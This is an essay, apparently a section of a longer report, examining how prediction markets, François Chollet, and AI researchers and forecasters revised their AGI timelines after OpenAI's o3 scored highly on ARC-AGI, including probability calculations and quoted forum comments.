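In another set of Manifold markets, traders bet on whether AGI, defined as the ability to perform any intellectual task a human can, will arrive before a given year. *Forecasting AGI* recorded a 47% chance of AGI before 2028 in early February 2025. A copy of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* saved that April shows 25%. In the meantime, the markets' creator had deleted their account, and traders were discussing in the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* whether to replace the rules with those of *AGI When?*. Some of the fall may be a reaction to this possible change, since *AGI When?* requires a formal Turing test, which is harder to satisfy than a general description of AGI.

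A one-year move is weak evidence given swings like these. Its timing suggests that o3 had some effect on *AGI When?*, but a move of that size would not have been unusual in a month without news.

### What traders expected of ARC-AGI

Traders had also bet on ARC-AGI directly, and those bets give some idea of how far they had anticipated the result. Shortly before the o3 announcement, Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* stood at 49%, with 202 traders and Ṁ370,000 traded. Traders thus thought it about as likely as not that someone would reach the required 85% within roughly a year, under stricter conditions than those of the o3-preview test.

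At the time, the same site's expected date for AGI was around 2030. The two figures are consistent only if many traders thought a machine could master ARC-AGI-1 years before AGI arrived. For those traders, o3's score was mostly news about ARC-AGI. It came sooner than expected, but they had not been counting on the benchmark to delay AGI.

Even bets on ARC-AGI itself depended partly on the detailed rules. Manifold's market *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* was based on the public leaderboard, so the o3-preview run that passed 85% did not count because it cost too much. One trader sold Ṁ477 of shares in the 2024 outcome and regretted trading before reading the rules.

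A trader on Manifold's market *Will we get AGI before 2027?* was surprised that its price was so high. The trader wrote that o3 might be "passing" benchmarks, but that no approach had yet shown a tendency towards general intelligence.

### Bets on an announcement by OpenAI

The main real-money contracts are bets on whether OpenAI will say that it has AGI. Polymarket has offered a new one each year, which pays $1 per share if OpenAI or an official representative announces by 31 December that the company has created AGI. Polymarket accepts as evidence either information from OpenAI or a consensus of credible reporting. Kalshi's version has several deadlines and relies only on OpenAI's statements. *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024), a register kept by the CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, lists Kalshi's contract as certified on 5 January 2024.

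| Polymarket contract | Amount traded | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement by the end of 2024 | $907,000 | Accrue's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?* |
| Announcement by the end of 2025 | $358,000 | Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* |
| Announcement by the end of 2026 (to June) | $78,000 | Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* |

These are small sums for a prediction market. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* mentions a Polymarket contract on how many times Elon Musk would tweet in one week, with $686,000 traded, almost twice the total for the 2025 AGI contract. According to The Information, bets on OpenAI's latest model came to nearly $10 million in one week of December 2025.

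The 2024 contract had eleven days left when OpenAI announced o3. Its price was a poor measure of expected AGI timelines, since even someone who now expected AGI in 2026 had no reason to buy. For the 2025 contracts, *Forecasting AGI* reports prices of 27% on Polymarket and 24% on Kalshi in early February 2025. By then traders had also seen Altman's blog post, DeepSeek R1 and the Stargate plan, so these prices don't isolate the effect of o3.

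Manifold's play-money market *Will OpenAI hint at or claim to have AGI by 2025 end?* gives a better before-and-after comparison. It counted a public claim or certain actions that OpenAI had reserved for AGI, such as excluding a system from its licence agreement with Microsoft. On 15 December 2024 the market stood at 24%, with 1,700 traders and Ṁ860,000 in trading to date.

After the announcement, one trader bought Yes shares and argued that beating human performance on ARC-AGI, in an official OpenAI presentation, might already count as a hint. Another disagreed, saying o3 was at human level in too few domains, and placed an order to bet Ṁ5,000 on No if the price reached 50%. Around the new year, shares on Manifold traded at 21% to 23%, slightly below the price before o3. If the price jumped in between, it fell back within about two weeks.

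By mid-January the market had risen to 33%. Altman had published his blog post in the meantime, and a trader quoted it while buying Yes. The post contained no new test results, but it seems to have moved this market more than o3 did. In the weeks after the Stargate announcement, another trader on Manifold bet on No at 25%, reasoning that such a long investment plan implied a slow timeline.

That makes sense for a bet on what a company will say. If A is the arrival of AGI by the deadline, the probability of an announcement is

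P(announcement) = P(A) × P(announcement | A) + P(not A) × P(announcement | not A).

*Forecasting AGI* recorded a 14% chance on Manifold that AGI would arrive in 2025 and a 27% chance on Polymarket that OpenAI would announce AGI. If traders on both sites agreed about AGI, and OpenAI was certain to announce it if it arrived, the other 13 points must come from the possibility that OpenAI would announce AGI without having it. That implies a 15% chance of a false announcement if AGI did not arrive. The chance must be higher if another company might reach AGI first or OpenAI might not announce it.

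OpenAI had reasons both to announce AGI early and to wait. *Forecasting AGI* suggests that the company might announce AGI to promote its technology. Traders on the Manifold market thought OpenAI's executives might want to get out of their agreement with Microsoft, under which Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. But the two companies had reportedly agreed to define AGI as a system that could generate at least $100 billion in profits, and traders took this as a reason to expect no claim for years. Reports of that definition circulated around the turn of the year and may have hidden a small price rise due to o3.

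OpenAI did not announce in 2025 that it had achieved AGI, and Yes shares in Polymarket's contract ended at a tenth of a cent. In December 2025, The Information reported that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance of an announcement in 2026. In February 2025, the implied chance of an announcement within the following eleven months had been about twice as high.

### Money tied up until 2030

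Another weakness of contracts with distant deadlines is that they can tie up buyers' money for years. In about April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page where users of a cryptocurrency wallet can trade Kalshi's contract, showed a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Anyone who bets on an announcement before 2030 may have to wait more than three and a half years for the payout.

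For a trader who thinks the true chance is 50% and could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a dollar paid at the end of 2029 is worth about 87 cents in April 2026. A Yes share is therefore worth about 43 cents to this trader, and so is a No share. If Yes costs between 43 and 57 cents, the trader has no reason to buy either, unless the exchange pays interest on the money. News that should change the probability by a few points can therefore leave the price in such a market unchanged.

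Some traders also doubt that winning would be worth anything. One Manifold comment about o3 said that if such an AGI existed, "we're all done for", so there would be no point in having mana. Traders who think this way won't bet on an early date even if they expect one, which makes the price too low.

It is hard to measure how much these effects distort a price, but one check is to compare forecasts about the Turing test. Kalshi has a contract on whether an AI will pass one before 2030, and Manifold and Metaculus both have questions on a specific version, the Kurzweil–Kapor wager. In November 2025, two markets on the wager were at 52% and 55% in the list of related markets on Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. A month earlier, forecasters had put the probability at 85% on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020).

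The returns traders give up while waiting for a payout can't explain a 30-point gap. With a 4% return available elsewhere, a trader who put the probability at 85% would still have paid about 72 cents for a $1 payout. The rest of the gap must come from who takes part, how often they revisit their forecasts, or how they expect the bet to be settled. Traders on *AGI When?* disagreed about how it would be settled. One thought Kurzweil should lose under the bet's terms because no company would ever train an AI to lie as well as the test requires, but that either bettor might concede. The difference in probability between Metaculus and Manifold was far larger than any change o3 could plausibly have caused on either site.

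### Share prices

Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora and a member of OpenAI's board, remarked that financial markets were still not pricing in AGI even though the o3 results were public. The remark can be read as a criticism of investors or as a reason to doubt that AGI was near.

The second reading has some merit. Stock markets are far larger than a Polymarket contract, and investors who foresaw AGI could make large profits by buying shares in the companies that would supply its chips and data centres. If o3 had brought AGI much closer, some investors should have noticed.

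Share prices reflect expected profits, and AGI could arrive without making today's listed companies much richer. Competition might pass the gains on to customers, or governments might tax or take over the technology. OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange. Investors could also have bought the same shares because they expected useful but ordinary AI products, and we can't tell from the price alone whether they expected AGI. Interest rates might be a better guide, since people who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save, which would raise rates, but government borrowing and inflation also affect rates.

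A sensible reaction to o3 could also have been too small to stand out in share prices. Suppose that AGI within a few years would double the value of a chip company, and that o3 raised the chance of this by 5 percentage points. The share price should then rise by about 5%, but a volatile technology share can easily gain or lose that much in a week for other reasons. The lack of a visible jump in December 2024 therefore doesn't show whether investors ignored o3, expected it, or moderately raised their forecasts.

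## How François Chollet, the test's author, changed his view

In June 2024 François Chollet thought language models were a detour on the way to AGI, and he gave no date for its arrival. In 2025 he reportedly cut his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five, and in March 2026 he predicted AGI by 2030. Unlike market prices and crowd medians, his forecasts came with public explanations, and they mostly followed from his reasoning. However, his explanation of how o3 worked was probably wrong in an important respect, and he changed his date more readily than his opinion of language models.

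### What he expected in June 2024

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Chollet and Mike Knoop for *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* on the day they launched the ARC Prize. Chollet described a language model as an enormous memory that stores many small programs, finds the one that matches a question and applies it. His example was the Caesar cipher, a code that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. Anyone who understands the method can use any shift, but Chollet said that models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in examples online, and not nine.

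Chollet expected larger models to keep getting more useful without getting more intelligent. He thought OpenAI had probably delayed AGI by five to ten years, because other companies had followed it in keeping research secret and nearly everyone in the field had moved to language models.

Chollet was sceptical that a language model would score 80% on ARC-AGI-1 within a year. If one did, he said, we would "quite possibly" be on track for AGI, provided that its developers had not trained it to anticipate the test, for example with millions of generated puzzles. He would also change his mind about language models if he saw enough cases of them adapting on the fly to tasks that were truly new to them.

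Patel's friends who expected AGI within a couple of years agreed that models lacked deliberate reasoning. They thought developers could add it fairly easily by rewarding models in training for chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. Chollet replied that reasoning was the hard part and memory the easy part. He favoured program synthesis, in which a computer builds a new program for each problem by trying combinations of simple operations. A neural network would suggest which combinations to try. He thought a system like this would solve ARC.

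Knoop was more pessimistic about the test, expecting ARC to take years to solve. He told Patel that the longer it went unsolved, the stronger the argument that AI progress had stalled. He gave no date for AGI either. When Patel asked whether success with a large model would change their views on AGI, Knoop said it would be motivating and that the contest would continue until someone published an open solution.

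Chollet still held this view in August. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* summarises a talk in which he attributed some of the models' apparent progress to human annotators, who were patching weak spots in ways that would not scale.

### The program-search account of o3

Four months after that talk, o3-preview scored 87.5%. In his report for ARC Prize, Chollet kept his picture of ordinary language models and proposed that o3 did something more:

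1. An ordinary model retrieves a stored program and applies it. This works for familiar tasks but fails when no stored program fits.
2. To solve an unfamiliar task, a system has to combine pieces of what it knows into a new program.
3. o3 does this while answering. It explores many possible chains of reasoning, each describing in words the steps that might solve the task.
4. A second model presumably judges which chains are promising, so that o3 can abandon bad ones and backtrack. Chollet compared this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which searches through possible moves with guidance from a neural network.
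5. The chosen chain serves as the new program, and the language model carries it out.

For the sliding puzzle described earlier, the chain might be to find the red square, find the blue one, move red towards blue, and stop when they touch. Each step is familiar, but the model's training data may never have combined them.

Chollet said he was speculating, since OpenAI had not disclosed how o3 worked. He thought the larger run used tens of millions of tokens per task because o3 was searching through a huge number of paths. He also saw two weaknesses compared with the system he had proposed in June. First, o3 wrote its solutions in words, so it could not test them by running them on the demonstrations, the way Greenblatt had tested GPT-4o's Python programs, and had to rely on another model's judgement. Second, he believed that o3 depended on examples of reasoning labelled by human experts, whereas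 AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself.

The account was influential. After quoting it, Willison wondered whether o3 still counted as a language model at all.

Nat McAleese of OpenAI gave a simpler account of o3. In comments included in *o3, Oh My*, a collection of reactions to the announcement, he wrote that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and that o3 came from more of the same training.

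In *OpenAI's o3*, Lambert called the comparison with AlphaZero's search misguided. The larger run used far more tokens than a model could write in one answer, but they were spread over 1,024 attempts, each short enough for a single model to write without a search system.

OpenAI's research also supports the simpler account. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares an early version of o3 with o1-ioi, a model that used answering strategies OpenAI's researchers had designed. o3 didn't use those strategies, yet its rating on the contest site Codeforces was 2724, compared with 2214 for o1-ioi. It had also found a way to check its work on some problems, by writing a slow, simple solution and comparing the results with those of a faster one. This casts doubt on Chollet's belief that such a model could not learn to generate and test solutions without human examples. But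 the evidence comes from programming contests, so it doesn't settle exactly how o3-preview chose its answers to ARC puzzles.

Chollet may still have been right that o3 worked out a new solution for each task, because a model can try an idea, reject it and try another within one long chain of reasoning. The claim that o3 used a separate search system with its own judge lacks evidence.

Whether o3 was a new kind of system matters for forecasts. Chollet concluded from o3 that "architecture is everything" and that further progress depended on new ideas. But if OpenAI had only given the same kind of model more reinforcement learning, yet more training might bring further gains without a new idea. The answer also affects how Chollet's June forecast is judged. The forecast was not wrong if o3 was a new kind of system, because no language model had then reached 80%. If McAleese was right, a language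 model had reached 80% in six months, by roughly the method that Patel's friends had suggested.

### What he concluded from the result

In his December report, Chollet wrote that all intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating. He also wrote that o3 was not AGI and predicted that it might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2. These claims are compatible, but they have different implications for when AGI might arrive.

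Chollet came closest to a forecast when he called on readers to update their intuitions. He noted that people could still solve the puzzles more cheaply than o3, but he expected costs to fall dramatically and advised readers to plan for such systems to compete with human work fairly soon. He said o3 was not AGI because it failed some very easy tasks. That judgment concerned only the present, so someone could accept it and still expect AGI two years later.

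In his ARC-AGI-2 prediction, Chollet warned that o3's new ability might be narrow. He expected smart people to score over 95% on the same test without training. He was right about o3, and if anything overestimated it. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* gives its score as 1% to 2%. A forecaster who trusted his warning in December had a reason to react less strongly to the ARC-AGI-1 result.

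Chollet played down that result further on 6 January 2025, writing on Bluesky that people did not appreciate how simple ARC-AGI-1 was. In his view, a system that fails the test has almost no ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A system that passes has at least some of this ability, or "non-zero fluid intelligence", but its score is little guide to how close it is to human intelligence.

This reading of the test is more modest than his earlier ones. In 2019 he had speculated that a human-level ARC solver could learn a wide range of tasks from a few examples, and in June 2024 he told Patel that a legitimate solution would probably be a huge milestone on the way to AGI. But o3 did not meet all of his original conditions. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* points out that he had also wanted solvers to need little specific training and to use computing power sparingly. He had also never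 equated passing with AGI. Noam Brown of OpenAI, who thought people were reading too much into the score, acknowledged that Chollet and Knoop had always been clear about this.

Still, anyone who treats failure on a test as evidence against language models has to treat success as evidence in their favour. Let H be the hypothesis that language models will lead to AGI within ten years. Before the result is known, a consistent forecaster's probabilities satisfy

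P(H) = P(pass) × P(H | pass) + P(fail) × P(H | fail).

Suppose the forecaster gives hypothesis H a 20% chance, thinks a pass is 20% likely, and would lower the chance of H to 15% after a failure. A pass must then raise it to 40%, since 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.20. Chollet published no such numbers, but he had cited language models' failures as evidence and doubted that they would pass soon. If o3 was a language model, its success should have changed his view of such models considerably.

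### From ten years to five

If Chollet gave his estimate of about ten years in 2024 and his estimate of about five years in 2025, his expected date for AGI moved from roughly 2034 to 2030. That is a bigger change than in the Metaculus median, which fell by 21 months around the same time.

His earlier statements suggest why he changed his view. In June 2024 he had said that he would change his mind if he saw evidence of AI adapting to new tasks, and in December he wrote that OpenAI's o-series models had fixed their predecessors' inability to recombine what they knew, citing their ARC-AGI-1 scores. The link between the ARC-AGI result and an earlier AGI date is therefore clearer for him than for any other forecaster discussed so far, although other developments in 2025 may also have influenced him.

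Chollet's new forecast depends partly on the success of program synthesis, which he founded a company, Ndea, to pursue, so it was not an endorsement of language models. According to Summify's automatic summary of his 27 March appearance on the podcast Lightcone (2026), he predicted AGI by 2030, around the time of ARC-AGI-6 or ARC-AGI-7, and thought its code might run to fewer than 10,000 lines. The Metaculus median that month was September 2032, so one of the best-known sceptics of language models expected AGI sooner than the crowd did. However, the two forecasts define AGI differently. Chollet's AGI has to learn new skills efficiently but doesn't have to build a model car, which Metaculus requires.

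Chollet's forecast date for AGI hardly moved between 2025 and March 2026, even though AI systems had largely solved ARC-AGI-2 by then. He attributed their success to additional rounds of reinforcement learning. He gave a similar explanation for the success of AI coding agents, which developers can train by automatically checking their work, such as whether a program passes its tests. He did not think these successes necessarily showed higher fluid intelligence.

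That may be correct, but it is in tension with what he told Patel about programmers in June 2024. He said that software development involved novelty all the time, and that an employer would probably notice on the first day if a programmer was a language model. He argued that if models could write software for problems they had never seen, nobody would need software engineers. By that standard, capable coding agents are at least some evidence that models can handle novelty.

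In the same interview, Chollet left himself room for a different conclusion by saying that memorisation could automate almost anything as long as the world didn't change, and that automation was not intelligence. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes his view of language models hard to test, because whether he counts a high score as intelligence or mere skill depends on how he thinks the model achieved it. He probably misjudged how o3 achieved its score.

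### A new test for each one that falls

Some critics think Chollet will always find another test. In *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, a forum thread, one participant predicted in March 2026 that Chollet would accuse companies of gaming ARC-AGI-3 and then release ARC-AGI-4, and imagined this going on for 25 years. Another replied that Chollet had never suggested otherwise. After the o3 announcement, the economist Robin Hanson made a similar but broader point, quoted in *o3, Oh My*, that AI had already reached human level on dozens of measures and might do so on dozens more before AGI.

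Chollet's new tests were under way before o3 was announced, so he did not invent them to explain away its results. Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in 2022, and in June 2024 he told Patel that the first version contained redundant tasks and needed replacing. By the time of the o3 announcement, ARC Prize had started on a third version. The successors also test different abilities. ARC-AGI-2 requires solvers to combine familiar concepts in new ways, and ARC-AGI-3 puts them in interactive environments where they have to discover the goal. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation.

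In his o3 report, Chollet also wrote that AGI will have arrived, and the series will end, when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that criterion, success on any one version is weak evidence of AGI, because designers may easily think of another. How long AI takes to master each version is more informative. If designers keep looking for such tasks and AI masters each new set faster than the last, the tasks are probably running out.

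ARC-AGI-1 went unbeaten for about five years. ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, and by September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on it under standard conditions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports a score of 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Chollet's forecast of ARC-AGI-6 or ARC-AGI-7 by 2030 implies about one new version a year. If future versions are beaten in six months, either ARC Prize will need more of them than he expected, or AGI by his criterion will arrive before 2030.

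## What other researchers and forecasters said they changed

Between December 2024 and March 2025, few people who publicly explained their reaction to o3 gave ARC-AGI as their reason for expecting AGI sooner. The clearest example of someone who did is a forum commenter who had trusted Chollet's argument against language models. Forecasters with numerical forecasts on record mostly cited long programming and research tasks, or the training method behind o1 and o3. Some well-informed people did not change their forecasts, including one who still expected AGI in 2027.

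### People who named ARC-AGI

In *o3*, Stein-Perlman (2024) summarised OpenAI's announcement for the Effective Altruism Forum. The next morning, a reader called tobycrisford described the ARC-AGI result as "a huge update". They had found Chollet's case against language models convincing, mainly because nobody had beaten the test he used to support it.

Before o3, tobycrisford thought there was a fairly significant chance that AGI was impossible this century and a significant chance that it would come very soon. After o3, tobycrisford found it much less plausible that AGI was still 100 years away, but did not give a median date.

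Chollet's reaction was a large part of why tobycrisford's view changed. Chollet called the result a breakthrough and described o3 as a new kind of system, whereas tobycrisford had expected him to say something like o3 had beaten the test in a way that went against its spirit. AGI looked closer to tobycrisford whether or not Chollet was right about o3, because either OpenAI had found the missing idea or language models could do more than Chollet had thought.

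Another reader, Hawk.Yang, replied that o3 was a concrete step towards AGI but still lacked permanent memory and the ability to plan long projects. Hawk.Yang was "not updating as much" as most people and still expected AGI in the 2030s. To tobycrisford, the 2030s already seemed close. Their views of o3 differed less than their earlier forecasts, since Hawk.Yang already expected AGI in the 2030s and so did not have to give up the idea of a century-long delay.

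A few people went further and said AGI had arrived. According to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3, Oh My*, Yana Welinder called o3 AGI because of its ARC-AGI score and later softened this to "partial AGI". Evan Mays, who worked on OpenAI's preparedness team, also called it AGI and then deleted the post. Neither claim lasted long enough to count as a changed forecast.

### People who moved for other reasons

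The best before-and-after record comes from *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue held a year before o3. Three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on the question gave their median estimate of how many years it would take until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said four, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy said 13, and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI said 40. In early 2025 Greenblatt, who had not taken part, reviewed the dialogue and asked how their views had changed. All three answered, and he added his own views.

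| Forecaster | Median in November 2023 | Median in early 2025 | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | about 2063 | about 2055 | AI companies' revenue; faster progress in reasoning |
| Cotra | about 2036 | one to two years after Greenblatt's | hours-long tasks solved sooner than expected |
| Greenblatt | a little before Cotra's | roughly 2031 or 2032 | faster benchmark progress; o1 and o3 as evidence about training |
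| Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2027 | no change |

Greenblatt's later date is calculated from his statement that he was now halfway, by geometric mean, between Cotra's and Kokotajlo's 2023 views. The geometric mean is √(4 × 13), or about 7.2 years, counted from either the dialogue or his comment.

The dates don't all refer to the same event. Greenblatt's main forecast, in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, is for AI that speeds up a laboratory's research as much as if its staff worked ten times faster. Cotra was comparing her forecast with his for that milestone. He expected AI that could do virtually all remote work about a year and a half after that milestone.

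Cotra explained her change in the most detail. In late 2023 and early 2024 she had funded several new tests of AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps. The tests used tasks that take an expert between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected models to master them in two to three years, but by January 2025 she thought it would be closer to one to one and a half. The tests she listed cover software engineering, machine-learning research, computer security and biology, and do not include ARC-AGI.

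One reader disputed part of this, pointing out that in a government evaluation of o1, no model had solved more than a few of the security tasks that took people over 40 minutes. Others replied that these times came from the fastest professional teams, so an ordinary specialist might need hours. If they were right, Cotra's description of what the agents could do is more accurate than the raw times suggest.

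Cotra also had a reason to forecast a later date. She had expected a working assistant that could book flights and restaurants to arrive before agents could manage hour-long programming tasks, but no such assistant had appeared. She wrote that if she had seen both, her forecast would have matched Kokotajlo's. She was therefore weighing surprising test results against disappointing everyday usefulness, and ARC-AGI scores had little bearing on either.

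Greenblatt gave o3 a larger role in his explanation. He cited the fast progress on benchmarks, and also cited o1 and o3 as evidence that reinforcement learning keeps working as developers do more of it. The ARC-AGI score was part of the public evidence for this, along with the mathematics and programming results, but he did not single that score out.

Greenblatt's change and Cotra's should not count as two separate pieces of evidence. Cotra wrote that she now deferred heavily to Greenblatt and to engineers at Redwood Research, where he works, and at METR, which tests what AI systems can do. When asked for his reasons, Greenblatt pointed to Cotra's comment.

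None of these forecasters gave ARC-AGI more weight, which is a little surprising. According to *AI Timelines*, all three participants agreed at the end of the 2023 dialogue that much better transfer learning would shorten their timelines substantially. Their example was an AI that trains on one genre of video game and then quickly learns another. ARC-AGI was the best-known attempt to measure something similar. Perhaps they did not think a puzzle score showed this ability, or had already seen enough of it elsewhere.

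Others changed their forecasts because of their own tests. In the LessWrong discussion of *o3*, the summary also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader described ten private logic puzzles they had written about two years earlier to measure progress towards AGI. OpenAI's o1 had solved one, and the reader doubted that o3 would do better. When DeepSeek's model solved two, the reader was "pretty shocked", largely because of one particular puzzle it solved, and became significantly more confident that language models could lead to AGI, though still less than 50%. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini later solved three.

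The reader with the private puzzles reacted much like tobycrisford. Each trusted a test that they expected models to fail, and each changed their mind when a model passed it. The reader explained that a single success could matter so much because the belief that models would never manage step-by-step reasoning can only be refuted once. Further successes would be less informative, except about speed.

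The speed of progress was a common reason for expecting AGI sooner. Jason Wei of OpenAI pointed out that o3 had come only three months after o1, and predicted much faster progress than under the old approach, which had produced a new model every year or two. Mowshowitz objected in *o3, Oh My* that OpenAI had tested o1 for safety before announcing it, but had announced o3 before safety testing. He put the real gap at four to five months. A reader on LessWrong thought it was even longer, since rumours of an o1 prototype went back to November 2023. Another thought it fair to compare announcement dates, because OpenAI would always have something newer in development. Progress was fast even by Mowshowitz's estimate, but anyone who extrapolated from the three-month gap was probably expecting too much.

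One participant in the discussion of *o3* argued that increased investment could bring AGI closer, regardless of what o3 itself could do. Progress might have stalled for years if investors had stopped at training systems costing about $30 billion, but after o1 and o3, the participant thought systems costing $100 billion to $200 billion were likely. If a stall had been the main obstacle, AGI was now a few years closer. The participant did not know how unlikely the larger systems had been before o1 and o3.

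Some of the clearest surprises were in mathematics. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, had published a median forecast of 25% on that test by the end of 2025, with an 80% interval from 14% to 60%. o3 reached his median a year early. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, had also expected that score to take more than a year. These forecasts show how large the surprise was, but they are about a test score, and neither man said how far the result moved his date for AGI.

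### What the authors of AI 2027 relied on

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and several others published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. It was probably that year's best-known forecast of short timelines. Its timelines model relies mainly on METR's measurements of the length of programming tasks that AI agents can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. AGI within a few years is hard to reach if that length doubles every seven months, but 2027 becomes possible if it doubles every four months or the doubling itself speeds up. The model also allows for the gap between doing well on tests and doing real work.

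One of the authors told a critic that his timelines would lengthen significantly if METR's trend faltered. He gave a 50% chance of AI that outperforms the best human programmers by mid-2028. Another author put his median in the early 2030s and regarded the scenario as fast, at about his 20th percentile. According to Wiblin, the writers expected such an AI to arrive about a year and a half later than in their story. None of these explanations involve ARC-AGI, though o3 may have affected them indirectly as an early example of large gains from reinforcement learning.

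### People who did not move

Kokotajlo kept his median forecast at 2027 because two surprises in 2024 roughly cancelled out. Agents had improved faster than he expected, but large new models were arriving more slowly, and OpenAI had not released GPT-5. o3 might have moved his forecast to an earlier date if the rest of the year had gone as he expected.

A reader of the LessWrong post *o3* asked the others how their AGI timelines had changed. One answered "~No update", having already taken the result into account in November 2023, when rumours appeared about Q*, a secret OpenAI reasoning project. Others objected that a demonstration should still add confidence after a rumour, just as seeing a coin land heads should make you more confident in a friend's cousin's claim that it favours heads. The reader replied that the update would be small for someone who was already 95% sure.

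The arithmetic supports the reply. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 if the new training method works and 20% if it doesn't. Someone 95% sure that it will work starts at

0.95 × 50% + 0.05 × 20% = 48.5%,

and rises only to 50% when it does. Someone who thought success no more likely than failure starts at 35% and should rise by 15 points.

The reader's earlier certainty is harder to verify. A critic said the claim was far outside what forecasters were predicting at the time and asked for a dated forecast. The reader could offer only a private message to Mowshowitz from December 2023, which gave no probabilities, and conceded that nobody else had to take the claim on trust.

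Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that people were "overindexing" on o3's ARC-AGI score, because the history of AI is full of tests that supposedly required superintelligence but were eventually passed by systems that turned out to be underwhelming. He was more excited by o3's FrontierMath result than by any other, and he expected the rate of progress from o1 to o3 to continue. His advice to give ARC-AGI less weight is compatible with a large change of mind for other reasons.

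In *o3, Oh My*, Mike Bober-Irizar gave a technical reason to discount o3's score. He argued that earlier language models had failed many ARC puzzles because they could not handle large grids, not because they could not find the rule. When he enlarged the puzzles without changing their solutions, o1-mini solved 80% fewer, though people have no such trouble with larger grids. If o3 was just the first model to read typical grids reliably, its score could rise sharply without a similar improvement in reasoning.

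A participant in the LessWrong discussion compared ARC to chess. Computers beat the world chess champion by checking 200 million moves a second, but the same approach failed at Go, where the number of possibilities grows much faster. ARC puzzles allow a limited range of rules, so a system that tries enough of them can do well. Scientific research might be more like Go, or harder still. The participant accepted that an AI that beat people at research by brute force would still have beaten them, and questioned only whether brute force would work for research.

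The most direct answer to this came from a reader who set aside the ARC-AGI result and pointed to OpenAI's rapid improvement on several kinds of task whose answers a computer can check. To the reader, this suggested a general training process that could take a model far beyond human level on any such task. Whether AGI was near then depended on how much useful work a computer can check, and the ARC-AGI score was little evidence of that.

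Ryan Kidd, who helps run a training programme for AI safety researchers, wrote *Scaling inference*, the January 2025 LessWrong post cited earlier for its assessment of Metaculus and Manifold. He concluded that AGI timelines were largely unchanged but "might be a year closer". He said his view was no better than the two sites' forecasts, so his post adds little to them.

### The sceptics and Mowshowitz's replies

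Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, objected to OpenAI's use of public training tasks. He also complained that enthusiasts were treating a demonstration as the arrival of AGI, though they had never tried the system and would not be able to for months. He thought o1 was not a general reasoner, since it worked only where developers could supply a lot of extra training data.

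Mowshowitz answered the complaint about hype by writing that, even leaving out o1 and o3, the models of late 2024 were far better than the original GPT-4. Marcus endorsed the question of why OpenAI would spend billions on GPT-5 if o3 was AGI. Mowshowitz replied that a sensible company would pursue both kinds of model and then combine them.

Mowshowitz and Marcus disagreed less about o3's generality than their tone suggests. Mowshowitz also denied that o3 was AGI, and he expected models of its kind to do best at mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answers. But unlike Marcus, he thought o3 might already be at AGI level in programming, which he considered the most important skill, and that if so, general ability was probably not far behind.

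A reader of *o3, Oh My* disputed that last step, arguing that real work is messy and that o3 had no long-term memory and could not keep learning. The reader could imagine that by the end of 2025 a model would be as good at every kind of task as o3 was at mathematics, but that AI's transformation of the economy would still be years away. Another reader, on LessWrong, compared o3 to a person with brain damage affecting memory and self-control, but thought engineers could add the missing parts fairly easily. The two camps disagree more about how hard those parts are to build than about o3's scores.

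*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, posted in the weeks after the announcement, discusses this disagreement. One commenter estimated about a 20% chance of AI that speeds up AI research tenfold by January 2027. The commenter suspected that even this would not much change the author's view of AGI by 2030, because the author believed that AGI needed further breakthroughs. Someone who believes this can reasonably keep the same forecast even as models master more tests.

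After Robin Hanson remarked that there would be dozens more milestones before AGI, Mowshowitz asked two models to list the milestones AI had already passed. One listed 15 and the other 30, which supports Hanson's account of the past. Mowshowitz doubted that dozens of tests like ARC-AGI were still to come, though ARC Prize was already preparing two.

Melanie Mitchell questioned how much o3's score shows, given the small number of tasks and the amount of computation used. Her reservations are reasons to update forecasts less, but they don't imply a particular date for AGI. Mowshowitz recommended her account of the result, which is consistent with his own advice not to overreact to ARC-AGI.

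### The heads of the AI companies

Wiblin lists confident statements that three company heads made in January 2025, but only Demis Hassabis had clearly moved his forecast earlier. In February 2024 he told Patel that he would not be surprised by AGI-like systems within a decade. The day before the o3 announcement, the New York Times quoted him saying that improvements in chatbots were slowing down. In January he estimated three to five years, which is consistent with "within a decade" but much more definite.

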